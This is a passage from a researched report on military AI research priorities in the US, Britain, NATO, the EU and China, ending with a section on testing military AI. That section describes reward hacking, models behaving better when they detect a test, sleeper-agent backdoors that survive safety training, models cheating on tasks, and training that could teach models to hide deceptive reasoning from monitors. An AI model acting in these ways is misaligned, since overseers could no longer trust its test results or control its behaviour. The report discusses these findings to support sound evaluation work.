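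The minefield project was meant to prove that mines could travel to where they were needed, tell warships from other vessels, and wait for an order before becoming active. A very large uncrewed submarine would carry torpedoes to a distant strait and release them. The torpedoes would compare what they detected with a library of ship sounds and radio signals, then pursue their targets. Engineers would start with surface craft, to show that machines could home in on a ship and coordinate an attack. If that worked, they would test underwater communication and finally the whole sequence with simulated explosions. The panel estimated the cost at $60 million over three years.

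The review noted that commercial underwater vehicles were generally too slow to catch a ship and might carry no more than a few hundred pounds of explosive, while one existing naval mine carried 1,350 pounds. A suitable torpedo was in development but might not be ready in time. Success would also have raised a legal question, because Directive 3000.09 exempts mines from its rules on autonomous weapons, and a mine that chases ships is hard to distinguish from an autonomous torpedo.

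For harder tasks, the panel recommended competitions that it called "stretch problems". The five subjects were early warning of social movements abroad, swarms of cheap machines, detecting intruders on networks of everyday devices, military vehicles that keep working through a cyberattack, and faster planning of air operations. The panel modelled the competitions on DARPA's races for driverless cars, which had helped to start today's industry. Competitors would mostly combine existing technology, and repeated contests would let them learn from failure. In the vehicle contest, prizes for successful defence would be ten times larger than those for successful attack, because attacking is easier.

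The contest on air operations had the clearest goal. Teams would have to cut the time needed to draw up the main plan for a day's air attacks from 12 hours to six, and then to one. The work took as many as 50 people, who had to finish a full day before the aircraft flew. The panel wanted testers, policy makers and operators to take part from the start, so that they could work out how to judge a planning system before anyone tried to buy one.

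### Road maps and money

In 2019 Tarraf and colleagues at RAND recommended actions within the Pentagon, work with outside groups and possible changes in law. Their recommendations included five-year road maps with measures of progress, and regular reviews of all Pentagon spending on AI. In a summary of the study, Tarraf (2019) noted that recent advances had come mainly from supervised learning, in which people label the examples, and especially from deep learning. That made data a management problem as much as a scientific one, because a laboratory that can develop a better algorithm by itself still cannot require a naval command to share its sonar recordings.

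DARPA made the largest research commitment of the period in September 2018, when it announced AI Next, a multi-year campaign of more than $2 billion. The agency divides the history of AI into waves. In the short version of their study, Tarraf and colleagues date the first, in which experts wrote down knowledge as rules, to the mid-1960s, and the second, based on statistics and machine learning, to the mid-1990s. AI Next was to produce a third wave of machines that adapt to context and explain their reasoning. It also funded work to make AI more robust and harder to deceive, and to reduce its need for data and power. JASON had listed most of the weaknesses this work addressed.

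The National Security Commission on AI asked for far more in 2021. It wanted the government to double spending on non-defence AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon to spend at least $8 billion a year on AI research and development by 2025. Its agenda included new learning methods, robustness, testing, and teamwork between people and machines. It also proposed a larger version of JASON's idea, a national pool of computing power and data for researchers who could not afford their own.

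### The January 2026 strategy

The AI strategy of the Department of War (2026) is a six-page memo dated 9 January, in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" fighting force. He described military AI as a race, driven by the accelerating pace of commercial innovation. At the center are seven "pace-setting projects":

- Swarm Forge, in which elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with and against AI
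- Agent Network, which develops AI agents to help commanders plan campaigns and manage battles, including strikes
- Ender's Foundry, which builds better simulations of combat
- Open Arsenal, which is supposed to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years"
- Project Grant, which aims to replace static deterrence with "dynamic pressure", a phrase the memo barely explains
- GenAI.mil, which gives commercial AI models to the Pentagon's three million staff
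- Enterprise Agents, which works out how to build and deploy agents for office work

Each project has a single accountable leader, reports progress every month, and had six months to give its first demonstration. None resembles a basic research program. Swarm Forge and Ender's Foundry are the nearest equivalents to the Defense Science Board's experiments. *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), testimony to Congress by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, describes Swarm Forge as a program for semi-autonomous swarms and Ender's Foundry as a partnership with DARPA.

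Hegseth made JASON's advice on data mandatory. Every part of the Pentagon had 30 days to deliver a catalog of its data, and any office that refused a request from the chief AI officer had seven days to justify the refusal. Hegseth wanted the data mainly for developers and operators, whereas JASON had wanted them for researchers.

The memo also promises substantial investment in computing. Stanley described a three-tier plan. National centers of more than 100 megawatts would train very large models on classified data, and regional centers of more than 10 megawatts would adapt models to local needs. Portable units of up to one megawatt would work near the fighting, even when cut off from networks. The Pentagon would rent commercial capacity while it built its own.

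Hegseth told the chief AI officer to have the latest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. Contracts must also allow "any lawful use", so that a company's own policies do not restrict what the armed forces do with its product. JASON anticipated part of this in 2017, when it warned that most AI models need periodic retraining and that the Pentagon would have to make its systems much easier to upgrade. It also said that testers should look for weaknesses outside the behaviour they expected, which takes time.

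Hegseth instead listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to be removed, along with obstacles in contracting, hiring and data sharing. A new board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. In the memo's most quoted passage, he wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which usually means getting an AI system to do what people intend, and he did not estimate either risk.

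The Defense Science Board had also called for speed in 2016, but it expected speed to come from trust, since units do not use machines they distrust. Under the memo, officials measure how fast systems are deployed, how much people use them and how they affect missions, and funding depends largely on these measures. Usage is easy to count, and by May 2026 GenAI.mil had more than 1.2 million users, according to Stanley. That shows that staff find it convenient, but it is weak evidence that its answers are right.

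Research continues. DARPA has its AI Forge program for university scientists, and Stanley's national computing centers would let the Pentagon train its own models. SERC's *Research Highlight* (2026) describes a Virginia Tech project on evaluating the resilience of AI, sponsored by the Pentagon office responsible for developmental testing. The Pentagon has therefore been funding research on how to do testing, which it also calls a blocker. The memo shows what the Pentagon's leaders ask their staff about every month. It is not a research budget, so its omission of basic science does not prove that anyone cut the funds.

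### What recurs and what vanishes

Four of these documents set out technical priorities in enough detail to compare.

| Priority | Defense Science Board, 2012 | Defense Science Board, 2016 | JASON, 2017 | Department of War, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | Yes, for specific gaps | Left to existing programs | Yes, central | Not mentioned |
| Testing and reliability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Treated as a possible obstacle |
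| Teamwork between people and AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through AI agents |
| Swarms | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shared data | No | In some projects | Yes, for research | Yes, by order |
| Shared computing | No | No | Yes, for research | Yes, for operations |
| Countering enemy autonomy | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rapid use of commercial AI | No | Yes | Limited | Yes, central |

Teamwork between people and machines is the only research priority that all four reviews share. In 2012 this meant an operator working with a vehicle, but by 2026 it often means an officer working with a chatbot. Data and computing have become more important as AI has come to depend on them.

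The list no longer includes basic research, or the idea that the Pentagon should win its operators' and the public's trust in its machines before using them widely. The 2016 panel had wanted every autonomous program to have a plan for explaining its safeguards to the public.

### Should the Pentagon leave research to companies?

The simplest argument for relying on companies is that they have far more money to spend. Stanley told Congress that the leading AI laboratories raised more than $120 billion in 2025, and that private investment in AI infrastructure exceeded $400 billion. The National Security Commission on AI wanted $8 billion a year for defence research, about 2% of that infrastructure investment. The two sums pay for different things, but no plausible research budget would let the Pentagon match private investment.

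Language is a good example of what companies can do without military prompting. In 2012 the Defense Science Board knew of no uncrewed vehicle that accepted instructions in ordinary language, and it called for basic research to make this possible. Companies then developed language models for their own customers, and the Pentagon can now buy them. The military did not have to pay for most of this progress, though connecting words to the objects around a robot is a further step.

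Stanley also argued that the armed forces often struggle to use new technology rather than to invent it. In Project Maven, which began in 2017, engineers built models to search drone video for threats. The models worked, but they were of little use to analysts who had to switch between eight unconnected screens. The project succeeded after engineers sat with the analysts and rebuilt their workflow. As head of the office that buys and deploys these tools, Stanley has an interest in this conclusion, but it fits the complaints of the 2012 panel, which found working technology that nobody was using.

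The argument against relying on companies is that the armed forces need AI to work in conditions that commercial products rarely face. Zacharias pointed out that commercial AI mostly does safe, repetitive and well-understood tasks in places where nobody is trying to defeat it. JASON noted that a product that meets 80% of a need may sell well, but the armed forces often need the other 20% too. Suppose a driver leads a convoy of self-driving trucks. This would work on a highway, but a company whose customers never drive in convoy has no reason to work out what the trucks should do when a traffic light changes halfway along the line, when one has a flat tire, or when the driver takes a wrong turn and they all have to reverse.

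The Defense Science Board warned in 2016 that autonomous technology was available almost anywhere in the world, and adversaries can also obtain publicly released models. If both sides have similar models, an advantage has to come from something else. Hegseth pointed to faster adoption and to two decades of combat data that he said no other military can replicate. He may be right, but data from Iraq and Afghanistan are probably a poor guide to fighting a country with its own jammers, submarines and air force.

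Buying a model also does not give the Pentagon everything it needs to use one. In 2019 one of its advisory boards wrote in *Campaign for an AI Ready Force* that AI could not be developed in a laboratory or bought from industry as a finished capability. It depends on data, computing, knowledge of the job, new tests and changes in how people work. This counts against both JASON's emphasis on research and Hegseth's emphasis on buying.

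There is a stronger case for dividing the work between the Pentagon and companies. It makes little sense for the Pentagon to compete with companies on general-purpose models, and JASON never suggested that it should. Public money does more good on research that has few other customers, such as sensing under attack, coordination without a radio link, and methods for testing machines that an enemy is trying to fool. The memo allows for such research but does not call for it.

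JASON's point about the smart buyer has also become more pressing. In 2017 the Pentagon could take years to choose a system. Under the 30-day rule, its officials have to judge one new model after another, each from a supplier that knows far more about it than they do.

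## Research priorities in Britain, Europe, NATO and China

America's allies want much the same from military AI as the Pentagon does: quicker decisions, cheaper weapons, and machines that work alongside people. They have smaller budgets, and Britain in particular plans to share the cost of research and testing. China has set some of the most ambitious goals, but outsiders find its military progress hard to check.

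### Britain's 2022 strategy

The *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2022), published in June 2022, divides the British defence ministry's AI work into "AI Now" and "AI Next". AI Now covers mature techniques that need little or no adaptation for military use, such as machine learning for logistics, maintenance and the analysis of surveillance data. AI Next is research that might give British forces a decisive advantage in war. Each branch of the ministry chooses its own AI Now projects. The central science program leads most of AI Next, where the technical and policy risks are higher.

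More than 200 AI research and development programs were already under way. The ministry focused its research on five problems: surveillance, command and communications, hostile acts short of war, new weapons such as swarms and hypersonic missiles, and moving forces through areas that an enemy is trying to close off. The ministry based this list on military needs, whereas JASON based its 2017 recommendations mostly on the state of the science.

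Project Wilton closely resembles the mine-hunting package that the Defense Science Board proposed in 2016. A single controller sets the objective for three vessels, which search for mines and revise their shared plan as they learn more. The vessels can work under manual control, remotely or autonomously. They were still in trials in 2022, under a £25 million agreement with industry.

The British Army first used AI on an operation in May 2021, when soldiers in Estonia tried a machine-learning tool that analysed terrain and other data for planners. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the tool greatly shortened planning and its results were at least as good as those of the human team. The ministry's account includes no measurements, so it is weak evidence of how useful the tool was.

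The ministry made teams of people and machines its default way of adopting AI, for ethical, legal and practical reasons. The practical reason was that machines process large amounts of data quickly, while people are better at judging incomplete information and deciding what ought to be done. The right degree of human control would vary with the system, the mission and the circumstances, which is about as flexible as the Pentagon's requirement for "appropriate levels" of human judgment. The ministry committed more firmly to keeping nuclear weapons under human political control at all times.

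The ministry called the difficulty of explaining AI decisions a significant risk to its plans. It wanted to test systems throughout their lives, because some might keep learning after deployment, and to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable. Some operators would need a licence and regular recertification, as drivers of military vehicles do. Suppliers would have to disclose their systems' limitations and show that their systems worked with other companies' products.

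But the ministry also wanted to approve some algorithms within hours. That might be realistic for a small update to a well-understood image classifier, if most tests run automatically. It is much harder to justify for a new system whose failures nobody has studied. The ministry left the details to a future framework for testing and certification.

The strategy assumes that countries that adopt AI successfully will prosper and the others will fall behind, but the ministry warned of "significant uncertainty" over when many AI technologies would mature. It told policymakers to consider "extreme and even existential risks", although neither its definition of AI nor its division into Now and Next singles out AGI.

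### The 2025 Strategic Defence Review

Three outsiders led Britain's next major review: the politician George Robertson, the retired general Richard Barrons and the foreign-policy expert Fiona Hill. For *The Strategic Defence Review 2025* (UK Government, 2025), they collected more than 8,000 responses from 1,700 individuals and organizations, and written contributions from over 200 companies. More than 150 experts also took part in panels that challenged the defence ministry's proposals. The consultation was far wider than JASON's 17 briefings, but only part of it concerned AI, because the review also covered subjects ranging from submarines to housing.

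The reviewers called a shift towards autonomy and AI an "immediate priority" for conventional forces. They wanted large numbers of uncrewed systems in service within five years, working with crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles. Cheap drones would add to the size of the force, and expensive platforms would do the tasks that the drones could not. The review covers the period to 2040 and sets out a vision for 2035. The reviewers chose not to set a fixed design for the armed forces because they expected technology and threats to keep changing.

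To get new technology into service, the reviewers wanted at least 10% of the equipment procurement budget spent on novel technologies each year. The ministry took an average of 6.5 years to award a contract worth more than £20 million, and the reviewers set a target of three months for the rapid purchase of commercial products. They also assigned early research and the adoption of commercial technology to separate organizations. The first would support outside scientists, and the second, with at least £400 million a year, would work with companies. Unlike the Pentagon's January 2026 memo, this arrangement gives research some protection from managers who want results within months.

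Chatham House's *I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review* (2025) explains that the team believed in "tempo dominance", the idea that the side that learns and adapts fastest wins. The main evidence is the war in Ukraine. Defence Secretary John Healey wrote in his foreword to the review that drones were killing more people there than traditional artillery.

The war in Ukraine is good evidence that armies must adapt quickly, but it is a weaker guide to what Britain should buy. Much of the fighting there is on land, within reach of small drones, while the Royal Navy has to find submarines in the North Atlantic. A drone that can make a short flight over a trench may be useless in a winter storm far from port. The reviewers accepted this and recommended designing uncrewed systems for the conditions they would operate in.

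They also mentioned AGI, which they defined as AI that matches or surpasses people's ability to understand, learn and apply knowledge across a range of situations unaided. They described forecasts of its arrival as "uncertain but shortening" and said it would have profound implications for defence. They gave no year, but cited the prospect of AGI as another reason to build shared data systems and networks.

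### What Britain has delivered

The government accepted all 62 of the reviewers' recommendations and promised a funding plan by autumn 2025. *The Defence Investment Plan* (UK Government, 2026) appeared on 30 June 2026, after what Breaking Defense's *Drones, fighters, armored vehicles* (2026) described as months of delay. It allocates £298 billion to defence over four years, including more than £5 billion for autonomous systems. In the *Defence Investment Plan oral statement* (UK Government), the minister called this Britain's largest ever investment in drone warfare.

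Several earlier targets were due by then or soon afterwards:

| Target | Original date | Position at the end of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing for secret data | End of 2022 | First usable version of a defence-wide secret cloud due later in 2026 |
| Refresh of the 2022 AI strategy | 2024 | New "Defence Strategic Approach to AI" promised |
| Defence Uncrewed Systems Centre, initial capability | February 2026 | Established in Swindon |
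| Digital Warfighter group | July 2026 | Work under way |
| Digital targeting web | 2027 | Used in an exercise; full capability planned for 2030–35 |

The cloud is the most worrying of these, because the ministry calls it the foundation of the targeting web. The system planned in 2022 may have been narrower than the defence-wide one planned now, so the two dates are not strictly comparable. Even so, the ministry is still waiting for basic computing that it once expected within months, and money for drones does not fix this.

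The targeting web connects sensors and weapons with the people or systems that decide what to do. For example, a ship might detect a target, and a commander could then choose between an F-35 aircraft, a drone and a cyberattack. The armed forces already use parts of the web. Rozouvan (2026) reported in *UK DIP 2026* that hundreds of soldiers took part in a May 2026 exercise that used it as part of Project ASGARD, the army's system for finding and striking targets faster.

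The UK Government had promised to deliver the web in 2027 but now plans to bring it to full capability between 2030 and 2035. It has budgeted £7.3 billion for the web and its underlying networks over the first four years, and at least £17 billion for the following period. Whatever the armed forces receive in 2027 will therefore be an early version. This is a normal way to develop software, but the promise of delivery in 2027 gave the public a more optimistic impression.

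The dates for individual drones vary with the difficulty of the task. In *UK drone transformation to strengthen Armed Forces* (UK Government, 2026), the government expected to bring StormShroud, a drone that disrupts enemy radars, into service during 2026. The army is due to receive up to 24 new surveillance drones by 2029, and up to 24 armed autonomous drones to fly with its Apache helicopters by 2030. The navy aims to have its first large autonomous vessels by 2030, including a prototype that carries missiles. The 2030 target for autonomous fighter jets is only a flying demonstrator, so the 2030 targets include both products meant for regular use and a test aircraft.

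The investment plan also has four budgets specifically for AI:

- £100 million for Taskforce RAID, which works on automated planning, swarms, intelligence analysis and understanding radio signals in contested areas
- £100 million for Project FRONTIER and related work, to prepare for "Transformational AI"
- £80 million for software that helps army commanders make decisions
- £20 million for analysing underwater surveillance data

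These come to £300 million, or about 0.1% of planned defence spending over the four years. Total spending on AI is much higher, because the ministry also pays for it within ships, aircraft and the targeting web. But the small sum for Transformational AI suggests that the ministry intends to prepare for it rather than build it.

Taskforce RAID is the closest British equivalent to the Pentagon's pace-setting projects. It reports directly to the head of the armed forces, has special freedoms to move quickly, and works in sprints of six to nine months. The government has also promised policies on "Dependable AI" and its responsible use. These will restrain the taskforce only if testers can stop a project at the end of a sprint, when its leaders most want to show a result.

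### NATO's twenty-year view

NATO has less power over research than a national government. It can recommend priorities and set common standards, but its members decide most of what to buy. In its trends report for 2025–2045, NATO's Science and Technology Organization lists a race for superiority in AI and quantum technology as one of six main trends.

An earlier edition, from 2020, was more specific about timing. The organization expected AI and autonomy to have major military effects within five to ten years, if they were not having them already, and quantum technology, biotechnology and new materials to take ten to twenty years. That put the major effects of AI and autonomy between 2025 and 2030. The use of drones in Ukraine supports the forecast for autonomy in a broad sense, though many of them have human pilots. A forecast of "major effects" is also easier to meet than a forecast of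 a specific task at a specific level of reliability.

NATO's AI strategy, adopted in 2021, focuses on making members' systems work together. The UK Ministry of Defence described plans for common standards and a network of centers where allies could develop and test AI with companies and universities. NATO's principles for responsible use include reliability, traceability and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

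Shared testing matters more to an alliance than to a single country. Suppose a British drone identifies a vehicle and passes its location to a Polish artillery unit. The Polish commander needs to know how often the drone is wrong, and whether the British tested it in similar weather and against similar jamming. If each country uses its own tests, the commander has to trust a result that may not be comparable with Polish ones. NATO's approach assumes that allies will share enough information to solve this problem, even when the data are secret or belong to a company.

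### The European Union's funds and conditions

The European Union influences defence research mainly by funding it. The European Defence Fund pays for joint projects by companies and researchers from several countries, and its 2025 work programme offered a little over €1 billion. The Fund sets its priorities through annual calls for proposals, so its planning horizon is shorter than NATO's, though the resulting equipment may take many years to reach the armed forces.

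The fund's rules exclude lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over decisions to select and engage people, with an exception for defensive early warning systems and countermeasures. This condition applies before research begins, earlier than the Pentagon's reviews under Directive 3000.09. However, it covers only what the fund pays for, so a member state can still develop such a weapon with its own money.

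Newer European funds put more emphasis on speed. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) describes SAFE, which offers €150 billion in defence loans, and AGILE, a €115 million fund. AGILE aims to award grants within four months and get technology to armed forces within one to three years. The paper is a proposal to governments and industry from researchers at fortiss, a research institute in Munich, rather than an official European plan.

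Their central problem is a "lifecycle paradox", in which armed forces buy hardware over decades but may need to change its software within days or hours. They think much of the answer already exists in civilian industries such as car manufacturing, where engineers build detailed models of a system and test its software in simulation. The missing part is evidence that these methods still work when an enemy jams the radio, corrupts the data or creates situations the designers never expected.

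Sofia and colleagues propose three stages. In 2026 and 2027, researchers would establish tests against hostile interference and try out communications that resist jamming. By 2029, they would demonstrate incremental certification, in which approval follows a system through its updates, and build an open benchmark for robustness. By 2030, real operators would test the complete process. Their institute could benefit from this program, since it offers its own tools and staff. Still, their schedule addresses a gap in the British plan, which does not explain how to approve software quickly without repeating every test or skipping the important ones.

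They also want the process to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes, so it mainly matters for products that also have civilian uses. A company that sells the same navigation software to farmers and an army may have to meet separate civilian and military requirements.

### China's milestones and "intelligentised" warfare

China's State Council, the central government's highest executive body, published the New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. It sets three national milestones:

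- By 2020, China's AI technology and applications would keep pace with the world's most advanced, with a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan.
- By 2025, China would achieve major breakthroughs in basic theory and lead the world in some technologies and applications. The core industry would exceed 400 billion yuan.
- By 2030, China would lead the world in AI overall and become its main center of AI innovation, with a core industry of more than 1 trillion yuan.

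Most of the plan concerns the civilian economy, but it also calls for closer links between civilian and military research. Military uses include command decisions, wargaming and equipment. The plan assumes that a country that leads in AI will gain economically and militarily, and that the state can speed this up by directing companies, universities and the armed forces towards shared goals.

Chinese military writers use the term "intelligentised warfare" for war in which AI affects command, intelligence and weapons throughout the armed forces. It follows "informatised warfare", which depends on networks and digital information. China's 2019 defence white paper stated that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". The country's leaders aim to largely complete military modernisation by 2035. That goal covers far more than AI and is not a forecast that autonomous weapons will dominate by then.

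Foreign governments infer China's military progress partly from the strength of its civilian AI. In 2022 the UK Ministry of Defence considered the United States the world leader in AI, but judged that China had become world class in many aspects, including talent. It also warned that China's policy of "Military Civil Fusion" left no clear line between the civilian and military economies, so a research partnership with a Chinese university or company might help the Chinese armed forces.

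This is a reasonable warning about exports and research partnerships, but it is weaker evidence of what Chinese units can do in a war. Chinese forces may find commercial AI as hard to adopt as the Pentagon has, and secrecy would make such problems harder for outsiders to see. Britain's 2025 defence review described China's military modernization as extraordinarily rapid, but its main examples were advanced platforms, missiles and nuclear weapons, which are easier to count than useful software.

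### Where they agree and differ with the US reviews

The strongest agreement is on teamwork between people and machines. Britain made this its default, and all four US documents compared earlier supported it. Since 2022, Britain and the Pentagon have both put more emphasis on deploying commercial technology quickly, and both now rely on small teams with direct access to senior leaders.

The documents differ more on testing. Britain's 2022 strategy and NATO's plans treat testing as a way to allow forces to adopt AI, because operators and allies need a reason to trust a system. The Defense Science Board agreed, but Hegseth's memo treats testing as an obstacle. Britain's later investment plan falls between these positions, giving Taskforce RAID unusual freedom but also promising new rules for dependable AI.

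Britain and the United States both let the required degree of human control depend on the circumstances. The European Defence Fund has a stricter condition, but only for its own grants. China supported a ban in 2018, but the ban's criteria were implausible, so this support gives little indication of which weapons China would be willing to give up.

A review's conclusions about AGI can depend heavily on when it is written. JASON advised only modest spending on AGI, but eight years later the British reviewers thought expected arrival dates were getting closer. They set deadlines for drones and data networks but recommended nothing as specific for AGI, so officials have little guidance on what to do if the shorter forecasts are right.

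## Testing whether military AI can be trusted

Every major US panel from 2012 to 2021 asked for better ways to test AI, and Britain and NATO have made similar requests. These requests recur because commanders who don't know how often a machine fails cannot sensibly decide which missions to give it, how many people should watch it, or whether a new version is better than the old one.

### The properties that researchers neglected

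In a 2017 passage quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, JASON found that AI researchers had not systematically addressed what engineers call the "ilities": reliability, maintainability, "debug-ability", evolvability, fragility and "attackability". When an autopilot misreads its altitude, a programmer can usually trace the fault to a few lines of code and correct them. But if a neural network mistakes a fuel truck for a missile launcher, the cause lies somewhere among millions of weights, and retraining the network to fix that mistake may create others.

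JASON also doubted that the usual methods of verification and validation would work on deep learning. Verification checks whether software meets its specification, and validation checks whether it does what its users need. JASON thought people had very little intuition for how deep networks fail, and considered this a potential obstacle to military use, especially in lethal systems, where someone must be accountable for mistakes.

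In 2016, the Defense Science Board said that engineers should establish at design time that a system is trustworthy for its intended missions. It also said that people or other machines should be able to tell at run time whether the system is still working within its "envelope of competence", and act if it isn't. The board included the second requirement because it thought some variation in the field was inevitable. For example, a drone that recognizes vehicles well in clear weather may do badly in smoke, and its operator needs to know that before acting on its reports.

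In 2019 Tarraf and colleagues wrote that weak test methods were a problem beyond the Pentagon, though they affected the Pentagon badly. They wanted every funded AI project to budget for testing. They divided military AI into enterprise uses (such as office work), mission support, and operational uses, and asked for particular attention to testing in the last two.

### Why ordinary testing falls short

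Conventional software can also kill people. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes how a timing error in a Patriot missile battery let through an Iraqi Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in 1991. In 2003, Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft. But programmers had written the rules those systems followed, so engineers could check them for mistakes. Engineers can't check a neural network this way because nobody writes the rules inside it.

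No one can write a complete specification of what a tank looks like in every light, or of what counts as hostile behaviour, so engineers give the network examples or rewards instead. The network may then learn to earn the reward without doing the intended task. CNAS describes an experiment in which people watched a robotic arm through a camera and rewarded it for grasping an object. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like a successful grasp.

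An AI system trained with a correct reward can still learn the wrong goal if its training conditions are too uniform. In another experiment, a software agent learned to complete obstacle courses that always had a coin at the right-hand end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went right. More tests on the original courses would never have exposed the error, because getting the coin and going right produced the same behaviour there. Military AI could fail in the same way, because war presents many conditions that are missing from the training data.

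An enemy makes this harder still, because tests on randomly chosen scenes estimate an average failure rate. Suppose a certain pattern of shadows makes a target recognizer fail, and occurs naturally in one scene in 10,000. The recognizer would look very reliable in trials, but an enemy who discovered the pattern could paint it on every truck, and the recognizer would then fail almost every time.

Finally, the model being tested may be replaced. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude does not change on its own after deployment, but Anthropic cannot update it like conventional software. The company has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one, and testers have to start again.

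### How many trials are enough

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ each time somebody uses it. The chance that it gets through $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 uses, testers need enough trials that a system with exactly that failure rate would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect score:

$$(1 - 0.0001)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9999} \approx 29{,}956$$

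A convenient approximation is $3/p$, or 30,000 trials. If one failure occurs, the testers need about 47,400 trials in total to reach the same conclusion.

The 30-day rule in the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy is a deadline for deploying newly released models, not a schedule for replacing them every month. Testers who start on the day of release have at most 30 days to test a model. If a supplier released a replacement every month, they would have no break between models.

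| Highest acceptable failure rate | Trials needed, with no failures | Trials per day over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1,000 |

A system that only just meets the standard will probably not pass. If its true failure rate were one in 20,000, half the rate allowed, its chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure would be about 22%. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would have to fail less than about once in 280,000 uses.

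How hard it is to run 1,000 trials a day depends on the system. A computer can put 1,000 questions to a chatbot in minutes, though checking the answers takes longer. Nobody can fire 1,000 missiles a day at a test range, so weapons testers have to rely on simulation, and they also need evidence that the simulation resembles the real world.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and representative of actual use. Thirty thousand video frames from ten flights are closer to ten trials than to 30,000, because frames from the same flight share weather, terrain and camera. Even a failure rate of one in 10,000 would produce 120 wrong answers a day if each of GenAI.mil's 1.2 million users asked one question daily.

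### When evidence carries over

Testers can sometimes reuse earlier evidence when a system changes. If engineers change the map display but not the model, earlier evidence about the model still holds, provided that operators use the model in the same way and in similar conditions.

A fixed safeguard around the model can save far more work. Imagine a small conventional program that blocks any attack outside an approved area. Suppose the model proposes a strike in the wrong place less than once in 100 uses, and the safeguard misses fewer than one in 100 of those proposals. The combined failure rate is then below

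$$0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$$

or one in 10,000. Each new model would need about 300 failure-free trials instead of 30,000, because the evidence about the safeguard would carry over. (The confidence in the combined result is a little lower, at least 90%, because it relies on two separate estimates.) The weak point is the assumption that the safeguard will catch the new model's mistakes as often as it caught the old one's. It cannot catch a strike on the wrong vehicle inside the approved area, and a new model might make more errors of that kind.

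Testers can also give the old and new models the same 30,000 cases and examine only those where the answers differ. If they have already checked the old model's answers and the two models disagree on 50 cases, they have only 50 new answers to judge. This reduces the human work but does not test situations missing from the original set.

A shared name and manufacturer is not a good reason to assume that test results for one AI model apply to another. CNAS reports that on some tests for misaligned behaviour, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 indicated that it might be undergoing a test less than 10% of the time, while its successor, Sonnet 4.5, did so more than 80% of the time. A tester who assumed the two versions behaved alike would have been badly wrong about this tendency, which affects the value of every other test.

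Reusing evidence also depends on somebody keeping it. In *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, advised agencies to collect lessons from their AI purchases and apply them to later ones.

### What current tests can and cannot show

Current tests work well for finding particular failures and comparing models on known tasks. They can also give a fair estimate of how often a model fails under the conditions tested. They are much weaker evidence of how a model will behave in unfamiliar conditions, or when it has no sign that anyone is testing it.

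Researchers have some direct evidence of this last problem. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognizing a test, the model misbehaved more often, so its ordinary test scores had made it look somewhat safer than it was. More realistic tests may help, but a convincing simulation of a war is expensive, and a model that has read a great deal about AI testing may still recognize it as a test.

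Tests can also miss hidden triggers. Anthropic researchers trained "sleeper agent" models to behave normally until they received a particular cue. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and the hidden behaviour survived further safety training. Because the researchers planted these triggers themselves, the experiment doesn't show that any supplier's product contains one, only that a clean test result can't rule one out. This matters to an armed force because its enemies would want to plant one.

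Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and monitors can sometimes catch a plan to deceive by reading it. CNAS warns buyers against simply rejecting models whose reasoning looks bad, because developers might respond by training the models to hide such reasoning, which would remove the warning sign but leave the behaviour in place. CNAS also wants buyers to examine how developers trained a model, not just its answers. That requires cooperation from suppliers who regard their training methods as trade secrets.

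Several models released in 2025 had a marked tendency to cheat on their tasks, but OpenAI and Anthropic later released more capable models that misbehaved less often. CNAS expects trust to replace ability as the main limit on military AI, because officials will want to give better models more data and authority. Failures that testers miss will then do more damage.

### Faster fielding with fewer testers

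In his January 2026 Department of War memo, Hegseth accepted "imperfect alignment" for the sake of speed, but his line about testing is ambiguous. He called for eliminating "blockers to" a list of activities that includes data sharing, hiring, and test and evaluation. A generous reading is that he wanted to remove whatever holds up testing. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he saw testing requirements as one of those policies. Both readings can be true, since testers themselves complain of slow access to data.

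Hegseth's two primary criteria for buying models were fast delivery and that the model be "objective", by which he meant free of ideological tuning. He did not give reliability the same status. He also wanted offices to accept one another's security approvals and to judge success through continuous experiments with operators in the field.

The Pentagon had already reduced its independent testing staff. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether weapons work before units receive them. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that in May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30, though the number was back up to 45 by September. The number of programs it oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, in some cases for ordinary reasons such as completed tests or cancellation.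 In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 fast-track programs for new weapons.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the remaining staff had more programs than they could handle, including some outside their expertise. The staff thought this made it more likely that weapons would reach units with undocumented faults. GAO did not identify a case of this, but a year is a short time for one to come to light, and an office with fewer testers is less likely to find one.

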